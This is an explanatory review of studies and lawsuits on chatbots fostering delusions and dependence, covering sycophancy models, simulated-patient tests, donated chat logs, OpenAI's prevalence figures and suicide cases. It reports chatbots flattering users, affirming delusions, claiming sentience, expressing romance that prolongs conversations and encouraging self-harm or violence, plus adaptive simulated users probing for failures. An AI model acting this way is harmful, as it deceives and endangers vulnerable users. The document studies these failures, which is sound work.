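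An impartial chatbot would give her worrying reports only 40% of the time, so she would almost certainly learn the truth. A sycophantic one makes the next report depend on what she already believes. If π is 0.5 and her belief that vaccines are dangerous is b, the chance of a worrying report is

0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.4

At the start, 45% of the reports are worrying, so the evidence still slightly favours the truth. But once b is above 0.6, more than half will be worrying, and the conversation tends to strengthen her false belief. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything, and an early run of reassuring reports could just as easily have made her confident that vaccines are safe.

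Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became almost certain of the falsehood. Even at π = 0.1, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. They cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, but it is based on how often models agree with users in a test, which is not quite the same as π.

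The researchers also tried two remedies. The first, preventing the chatbot from making things up, reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Each piece of evidence about a safe vaccine has a 40% chance of being worrying. An impartial chatbot therefore gives a worried user a worrying fact in 40% of rounds, but a truthful sycophant with two pieces to choose from can do so in 64% (1 − 0.6²).

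The second remedy was to warn the user, who then had to work out both how sycophantic the chatbot was and whether vaccines were safe. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that flattered her nearly all the time was easier to detect, and she learned to ignore it. When users were warned, a chatbot that selected true facts caused more spirals than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to notice.

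The "ideal Bayesian" of the title is less ideal than the phrase suggests, at least before the warning, because her reasoning, though perfect, starts from a false assumption about the chatbot. The results for warned users better support the claim that rationality is not enough protection, but the effects on those users are smaller.

The model is also much simpler than real life, with only two possible answers and a user whose only source of information is the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues treat her as the most resistant user we could hope for, though a real person can ring a doctor or ask a sister, and one such conversation might outweigh many of the chatbot's reports. But real users may also be lonely, short of sleep or in love with the chatbot, which could make them easier to mislead. The model shows that agreement can be enough to create a confident false belief, but not how often this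 happens.

### Simulated patients and extremists

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous conversations without anyone getting hurt. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) created 50 fictional patients with conditions such as panic disorder, addiction and paranoia. GPT-5.2 played the patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with three chatbots, judged each chatbot reply, and ended the conversation at the first failure. Failures included promising that everything would definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, presenting the chatbot as the patient's main support, and endorsing a harmful belief or self-harm.

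The researchers compared patients who followed a fixed plan that became gradually more demanding with others who adapted to the chatbot's replies and exploited any weakness.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a failure, fixed plan | Average turn of first failure, fixed plan | Average turn of first failure, adaptive patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
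| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| Average | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

With adaptive patients, each chatbot failed in 88% of conversations. This was almost the same rate as with the fixed plan, but the failures came about twice as early. In around half of them, the chatbot promised certainty, such as by telling an anxious patient that nothing would go wrong. Many friends would say the same, but it can reinforce a cycle of seeking reassurance in someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots endorsed self-harm much less often.

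These figures are weaker evidence of drift than they appear. If a chatbot had a constant 10% chance of failing on each turn, 88% of 20-turn conversations would still include a failure (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the first failure would come at about turn 7 on average. With the fixed plan, the average was later, at turn 9.21, so the risk probably did rise during the conversation. But the patients also became more demanding, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their pressure from that of length. The adaptive patients showed that a determined user can get a bad reply within five turns.

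The same difficulty affects *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study of extremism by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The study tested ten chatbots with conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two human analysts played the users, sent up to ten prompts per conversation, and rated about 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). The average rating for the nine mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end.

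On this scale, 2 means that a reply engages mildly with the topic without endorsing it, so the typical reply was still far from dangerous. About one mainstream reply in 30 was high-risk, and these more often supported a conspiracy theory than called for violence. The analysts wrote their own follow-up questions to probe weaknesses they found, which could explain some of the increase. Claude consistently steered users away from extremism, so the increase was not inevitable.

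The three companion products, Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, were riskier than the mainstream general assistants and more likely to offer uncritical or emotional validation. This is useful evidence because few tests of long conversations include companion apps. However, the researchers set up the companion characters to be loyal, "edgy" and "judgement-free". Users can choose such traits too, but gentler characters might have scored differently.

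### The same message after 0, 50 and 116 turns

A fairer test of how conversation length affects replies keeps the final message the same and changes only what comes before it. Nicholls and colleagues did this with a fictional user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. One of the researchers played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

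The researchers then sent five models new messages from Lee, such as questions about stopping his psychiatric medication or cutting off his family. They tested 12 messages with none of this conversation, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, and four more only with the full conversation. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

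| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change, since it was risky from the start |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Slightly less risky and much safer |

GPT-4o worsened most clearly. Its average risk rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. At first it denied having emotions or consciousness, but after the full conversation it described itself as an emerging mind. When Lee hinted at suicide by comparing his body to a chrysalis, it told him he was on the threshold of a new beginning.

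GPT-5.2's average safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns. With no history it sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphors, but after 50 turns it took his earlier messages as signs that he was ill. Claude often interrupted the shared story, apologised for having encouraged it and urged Lee to contact someone he trusted. But after the full conversation, while trying to talk him out of recruiting followers, it once assured him that "the ledger is real", meaning the log of evidence.

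This is strong evidence that a longer context need not weaken a model's safeguards. An early hint of delusion may look like a question about philosophy, but after 50 turns a model has much more evidence to recognise it by. Whether a model uses that evidence to help the user or to continue the story seems to depend on its training. The two safer models used the long conversation better than the others did.

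The experiment was small, however. It used one fictional man, one main delusion and, in nearly every case, a single reply to each message. The models also continued a conversation that another chatbot had written, so the test shows how well they escape a spiral but not whether they would have helped create one. The version of GPT-4o tested was the original 2024 release, not the more sycophantic update of April 2025.

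### Newer models and real transcripts

Moore and colleagues replaced the fictional user with messages from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They took extracts from these people's conversations, usually about 20 messages long, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. Each new reply was left out of later tests, which continued from the original transcript, so every model was given the same history. GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour.

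GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o. Its rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, was 15.6%, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. It almost never helped users harm themselves or others, and it discouraged harm in 63.2% of relevant replies.

Newer or larger models did not always behave better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% on relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, about twice the 13.6% of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviour in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Longer reasoning before answering made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's behaviour. In one case, a Qwen model used its written reasoning to justify telling a user that it was alive, on the grounds that the conversation was a story. These rates are for systems from earlier in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released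 stronger models.

The researchers also tested the extracts with up to several hundred earlier messages included. With 350 more messages, replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. As the context grew, GPT-5.4 became more likely to show delusional behaviour and less likely to discourage violence.

This seems to conflict with Nicholls and colleagues, who found that the closely related GPT-5.2 became safer. One possible reason is that their test messages were obvious warning signs, while many messages in real transcripts are more ambiguous. The real conversations were also much longer, and a model that copes well at 116 turns could still get worse after several hundred messages. The two versions of GPT-5 may also simply differ. For now, some models seem to improve with context in some conversations, but it would be unwise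 to assume that a new model will stay safe in long ones.

### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Simulated users are useful for comparing chatbots and finding the causes of harmful replies, but they are a poor way to estimate how often real people get such replies. Cheng and colleagues found an 87.3% failure rate using simulated patients designed to push a chatbot past its limits, which most people who tell a chatbot about a bad day don't try to do.

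A model that plays a vulnerable person may also write unrealistically. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that it can portray a gradual crisis over a long conversation, which is why a researcher played Lee. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which created simulated users from people's old Reddit posts, warns that the two models in such a test may reinforce each other. If both tend to become mystical when they talk about consciousness, their conversation could escalate more easily than one with a person who gets bored or has other things to do.

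Some studies try to reduce these problems. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two raters trained in clinical psychology checked whether the simulated users expressed the intended distress and delusions. Lu and colleagues used three models to simulate users and had people read all the transcripts. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 scripted messages. This makes the comparison fair, but the scripted user cannot react to a good reply by calming down, arguing or leaving, as a real person might.

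Simulated conversations are also limited by their length. Most have 8 to 20 turns, and *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), one of the first tests of this kind, used 12-turn conversations. People whose delusions involve a chatbot have often exchanged hundreds or thousands of messages with it. Simulations also tend to leave out memory, voice and months of shared history, so they may understate the risk to the heaviest users and overstate it for everyone else.

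Different methods agree on some differences between models. *SimAI* (2026), which used psychological models to generate vulnerable users, found GPT-4o the riskiest of three chatbots and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. Nicholls and colleagues, using a human to play the user, had also found Claude much safer than the other two. This agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a quirk of one simulation, but both tests were artificial and could still miss the same things.

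Tests through a developer's interface could miss some of what users of the app experience, even when they replay real transcripts. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the messages from such transcripts again, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations, most of which had also used GPT-4o. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the researchers had chosen extracts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. The rest may have come from differences in the replay, such as the lack of stored memories, the lack of ChatGPT's own instructions or a different version of the model.

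## What records of real conversations show

Outside researchers who want to study real conversations depend on users to donate their logs. The companies hold nearly all the other logs and publish a few percentages from them.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the mostly Stanford-based team ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people with such experiences, whose founder told Futurism it had received 350 cases.

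The researchers studied only logs that showed evidence of delusions. About half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, and one decided to tell space agencies about a way to see the future. Another, who was writing a screenplay, fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. One participant's logs held 121,415 messages, or 31% of the collection, and the two largest sets of logs made up almost half. Percentages of all messages therefore mostly describe a few people, and for some results the researchers averaged over participants instead. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

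The team wrote 28 codes, such as "the user expresses romantic interest" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but codes about suicide, self-harm and violence required at least 9.

People then checked 560 of the model's decisions and agreed with 78% of them, but the model applied the codes too freely. Half of the check used randomly chosen messages, ten for each code. In these 280 cases, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25, with 19 in common. If that sample is typical, the model counted about twice as many matches as people would have, though its accuracy varied a lot from code to code.

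With that caution, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Even if half of the sycophancy labels were wrong, more than 35% of the chatbots' messages would still have been sycophantic.

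### Romance and the length of conversations

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The researchers label these figures as odds ratios in their chart caption, and odds ratios look larger than ordinary ratios when an event is common. For example, if a chatbot was romantic in 10% of ordinary stretches of conversation, an odds ratio of 7.4 would mean it was romantic in 45% of stretches after a user expressed romantic interest, or 4.5 times as often.

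The association is strong either way, but it does not prove that the user's message prompted the chatbot's. Someone who role-plays a love affair every night will send and receive many romantic messages, while someone inventing a new physics may see few. Combining their logs could produce a high ratio even if neither side influenced the other from one message to the next.

The researchers also tested which messages came before a long continuation. For each message they predicted N, the number of messages left in the conversation, with a regression of roughly this form:

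log N = α + β × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + γ × (position in the conversation)

A message with the code predicts e^β times as many remaining messages as one without it, so a β of 0.69 means twice as many. Romantic messages from either side predicted more than twice as many remaining messages. Claims of sentience also predicted much longer conversations.

Romance may keep people talking, or people may become romantic because they have already talked for a long time. A third cause, such as a lonely weekend, could produce both. In the *DelusionEval* replays, a longer context made declarations of feeling and similar replies more common, which supports the second explanation. The goodbye experiments support the first, since some replies kept people in the chat. Both probably happen, but these logs are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

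Interviews give limited evidence about the order of events. The nine people interviewed for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026) had often begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or role-play. This suggests that intimacy tends to come late, though people who have been through a crisis may remember its beginning as more innocent than it was.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

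Two researchers read every message Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, and used only those. Their check removed false alarms but could not recover messages Gemini had missed.

| What the chatbot did | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
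| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a chatbot could do more than one of these things. One passage in the paper gives 17% as the rate of encouraging violence, but that seems to be an error, since 16.7% is the rate of discouraging it. Moore and colleagues note that acknowledging painful feelings can help people, so the cases in the first row are not necessarily failures.

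One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the company's staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and endorsed retribution if he still wanted it afterwards.

The percentages rest on few cases. For suicidal messages, 9.9% is about seven of 69. If those 69 messages were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, but messages from the same person are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater. The rates also come from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, mostly with GPT-4o. They are good evidence that chatbots repeatedly failed real people in danger, but they do not show how likely an ordinary user is to get such a reply today.

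### How three chatbots answered vulnerable users

Users' vulnerable moments are mostly much less extreme. Chu and colleagues studied what chatbots do when users are upset, ask for help with a personal problem or state an important belief. Users of Replika and Character.AI had donated 553 transcripts. The researchers removed very short chats and role-play unconnected with the user's own life, which left 145. They also used conversations from 110 people who had talked once a week for four weeks to a research chatbot running on GPT-4.1. This chatbot remembered earlier sessions and had minimal instructions, so it was not the same product as ChatGPT.

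The analysis reverses the decision model that XiaoIce's makers used. They chose a reward and looked for replies that would earn it, while Chu and colleagues started from the replies and inferred a reward that would explain them. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and here it had four steps:

1. Gemini labelled each user message as one of five states, s: distress with an outside cause, inner distress, a request for help, an important belief, or none of these.
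2. It labelled each reply as one of seven actions, a, such as giving advice, asking a follow-up question or agreeing with a belief.
3. The researchers estimated how often each state followed each combination of state and reply.
4. They found the rewards that best explained the chatbot's choices, and from these calculated the probability of each kind of reply in each state:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

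Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after reply a, and the sum covers all seven kinds of reply. If Q is one unit higher for advice than for a follow-up question, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to give advice as to ask a follow-up question.

The inferred reward is only a statistical summary of behaviour. On conversations held back for testing, the method did about as well overall as counting which replies followed which messages, so the results are best read as smoothed frequencies.

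When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give practical advice, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no typical response, probably because its transcripts came from many different characters. When users asked for help, all three mostly gave practical support, with no clear difference between them.

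Chu and colleagues warn that these differences reflect how the conversations were collected as well as which chatbot was used. A person who chooses which Replika chat to donate may behave differently from a research participant with a weekly appointment. The Replika conversations also varied widely in length. The median was 30 turns, but a few very long conversations raised the average to 564.

Change over time could be measured only in the GPT-4.1 conversations. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that the model asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. For distress with an outside cause, it fell by 6.5 points a week. After inner distress, the share of replies that set limits, suggested outside help or challenged what the user had said rose by almost 4 points a week. Replies that set limits accounted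 for 55% of that rise, suggestions of outside help for 37%, and challenges for only 8%.

The researchers interpret this as gradual disengagement by the chatbot. Users had not become more or less distressed overall, and a second model's labels showed the same trend. But the chatbot had a memory, so by the fourth week it may have needed to ask less because it already knew about a user's boss or divorce. Referring someone to outside help can also be the right response. The labels do not record what users needed, so we cannot tell from them whether the change was good or bad for users.

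The comparisons between groups of users are more tentative, since several groups were small and Chu and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory. GPT-4.1 asked people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness fewer follow-up questions when they described distress with an outside cause. Replika asked such people more questions when their distress was internal.

### What the companies count

Companies can search far more conversations than people will donate, but they have to choose to do so. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

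In March 2025 OpenAI published *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, written jointly with the MIT Media Lab. The paper reports an analysis of emotional use across millions of ChatGPT conversations, more than any donated collection can provide, and a randomised trial of ChatGPT's effects on users.

According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people want emotional support, advice or companionship. The estimate covers all use of this kind, much of which may be harmless or helpful. For example, a person who asks how to apologise to a friend could count towards the 2.9% without depending on Claude.

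*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gives estimates of possible harm. To measure emotional attachment, OpenAI looked for signs that a user was attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This measure is close to emotional dependence, though it does not require distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | People, if there are 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
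|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The column of people multiplies each rate by 800 million users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Platformer did the same calculation for psychosis and mania when the estimates came out. By October 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If the rates had stayed the same and all of these people used it weekly, 0.15% would be 1.8 million. There is no good reason to assume the rates stayed the same, because both the models and the users have changed.

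The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The total in October 2025 was between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people. It would be at the low end if the two larger groups were the same people and included everyone in the smallest group, and at the high end if nobody was in more than one group.

A weekly figure also doesn't determine the yearly total. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week. A company that can follow accounts over time could work out the number.

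Users who seemed attached to ChatGPT made up 0.15% of weekly users, and messages showing attachment made up 0.03% of all messages. These figures allow a rough estimate of what share of these users' messages showed attachment. If they sent as many messages as the average user, the share would be one in five. If they sent ten times as many, which is quite possible for people who rely on a chatbot, it would be one in fifty.

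None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused the problem. Many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some will mention them to whatever they talk to most. The estimates do show that even a small percentage of bad replies could affect many people.

### How classifier errors distort a rare rate

OpenAI's estimates depend on software that flags conversations, and such software makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real cases and flags some people wrongly. If p is the true share of users with a problem, r is the share of them that the software catches, and q is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then the flagged share f is

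f = p × r + (1 − p) × q

When a problem is rare, the second term matters a lot even if q is tiny, because almost everybody belongs to "everyone else". Here are two invented cases that would both produce a figure of 0.15%:

| | Many false alarms | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| People who really have the problem | 800,000 | 2.4 million |
| Share of them flagged (r) | 80% | 50% |
| Share of everyone else flagged (q) | 0.07% | 0% |
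| Correct flags | 640,000 | 1.2 million |
| False flags | about 560,000 | 0 |
| Total flagged | about 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

In the first case, the software correctly classifies 99.93% of the people without the problem, yet nearly half of its flags are wrong. The true number of people with the problem is three times as large in the second case, but the published percentage would be the same.

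OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It said it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates might change materially. But it gave no figures for r or q, so readers cannot correct the estimates. We also don't know whether OpenAI had already adjusted the estimates for known errors.

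The correction can be large. In the Stanford logs, people confirmed 85% of Gemini's flags for suicidal content but only 62% of its flags for violent content, although the model applied the same strict threshold to both. These percentages may not apply to ChatGPT as a whole, because if a sign is rarer among ordinary users than among the 19 donors, a larger share of the flags will be false, even if the software is equally good.

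The 69 confirmed suicidal messages are less than 0.02% of the messages in the Stanford logs, while OpenAI's figure for its general traffic was 0.05%. It would be surprising if people who had suffered serious harm wrote about suicide less often than ordinary users did. The difference probably arises because OpenAI included implicit signs and the Stanford team used a high threshold. Many of the Stanford participants were also caught up in delusions rather than despair, which may have lowered the count.

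OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by about 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It did not report how common such replies had been, so the number of people who still got one is unknown. A 65% cut would take a failure rate of 10% down to 3.5%, or a rate of 2% down to 0.7%. Experts also disagreed about what counted as a bad reply, agreeing 71% to 77% of the time.

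People could check some flags by hand, but OpenAI seems to have had too few reviewers for the volume. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Even a few thousand flagged and unflagged conversations, chosen at random, would let outsiders estimate r and q, although the unflagged sample would have to be much larger to include enough missed cases.

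### Newer figures on teenagers

OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, covered how long they used ChatGPT rather than their distress. Teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

The average is reassuring about typical use, but the 2% figure matters more for research on long conversations. Among a million teenagers, 2% would be 20,000. The news report does not specify whether that is the share in a day, in a month or ever, which also makes a difference.

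OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. It presented this as a sign that its safeguards worked. But some of these conversations would have ended in that time anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group of users and compare how soon they stopped with how soon the others did.

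Outsiders can test some safeguards without access to anyone's logs. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that the parent received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If so, the system could fail to alert parents when a teenager first mentions suicide.

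## Deaths, injuries and court cases

Lawsuits can reveal conversations that nobody would have donated, including those of people who have died. In the United States, a civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiffs say happened. The company can ask the judge to dismiss the case before anyone tests the evidence. If the case continues, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before a trial or settlement, a process called discovery.

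A complete chat log can show what the user and chatbot wrote and in what order, and discovery can show what the company knew about the danger and when. But a handful of cases cannot show how often such harm happens. At roughly the world average suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year, more than 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it about their feelings.

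It is also hard to know whether a particular person would have come to harm without the chatbot, even if a jury decides that the chatbot probably contributed to their death.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The fullest court summary of her allegations is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, so the allegations below are not court findings.

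Garcia alleged that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys, or "Dany". In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without her, and that they both got "really depressed" when they were apart. The character asked him to stay faithful and not to encourage other women's interest. Some of his conversations with the characters were sexual.

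His parents noticed that he was spending more time alone and had quit the school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. In late February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and asked the character what it would say if he could "come home" to it right now. The character encouraged him to come home, and he took his own life moments later.

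"Come home" is harmless in most conversations, and a filter that checks one message at a time would probably miss it. But Sewell had written earlier that the world was cruel and that he would keep living so that he could get back to her. Someone who had read both messages might have been alarmed. The chatbot's overall effect is also hard to judge, because at that point he gave his attachment to it as his reason for staying alive.

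### The ruling on speech and product liability

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims because users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that Character.AI could invoke its users' right, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech.

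The companies had compared Character.AI's characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that they had to explain how the two were alike. Games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, but the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She relied partly on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool.

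The ruling left open whether chatbots' words are protected. On its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately.

Character.AI's second defence was that it provided a service, not a product. Strict product liability, which can make a company pay for a defect even if it was not careless, applies only to products. Conway treated the app as a product for claims of harm from its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims of harm from the ideas or expressions in a conversation.

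The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. An age check is clearly part of the design. A declaration of love is expression, but the company's training and instructions affect how likely the chatbot is to make one. Much of the evidence about long conversations falls between the two.

The companies also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. Garcia conceded that they did not have custody of him, as a hospital does of a patient. Conway still found a duty on the facts alleged, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let the claim that Google had aided Character.AI proceed, because Garcia alleged that Google had provided essential computing services and that its staff had warned about the underlying technology. Conway rejected outright only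 the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

A Character.AI spokesperson said the company would keep fighting the case and had safety features to protect minors (Claims Journal, 2025). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

On 7 January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not disclosed, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. KEYT reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. In late February Garcia's settlement was still pending, and lawyers were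 arguing over their fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Because of the settlement, no jury weighed the chat logs against Sewell's other difficulties.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Courthouse News, they allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to being his "suicide coach". They say it affirmed his feeling that life was meaningless and helped him plan his death. They argue that it was working "exactly as designed" because it was built to validate whatever he said.

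Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do the same for self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published the post in which it acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

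According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died.

Even the lowest of these totals would be a strong reason for a person to review the account. But the totals vary widely with the threshold used, and a flag does not prove that an employee saw the message. The rise over time may be more informative than the total, because occasional false alarms would not explain a steep increase unless Adam was also writing much more.

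OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using it for self-harm. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The Raines' count and OpenAI's could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the conversation that made the recommendation necessary. If it did so 100 times, OpenAI can cite this as persistence, while the family can argue that the safeguard had failed and the company should have tried something else.

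In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. Before trial, one court in San Francisco will handle the issues the cases share, such as whether GPT-4o was a defective product. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

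### Adults with delusions

Several later plaintiffs say ChatGPT strengthened an adult's delusions. In the best-known case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). His estate has also sued, and its lawyers at Hagens Berman say he spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT in the months before the deaths.

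The lawyers also describe Soelberg's delusions as related to his mental illness. OpenAI could use this to argue that he was already dangerous. The estate can reply that a product used by hundreds of millions of people will reach some who are ill, and should not make them worse. The simulated patients and real transcripts discussed earlier support the estate's claim that such a spiral is possible, but they cannot show how Soelberg would have behaved without ChatGPT.

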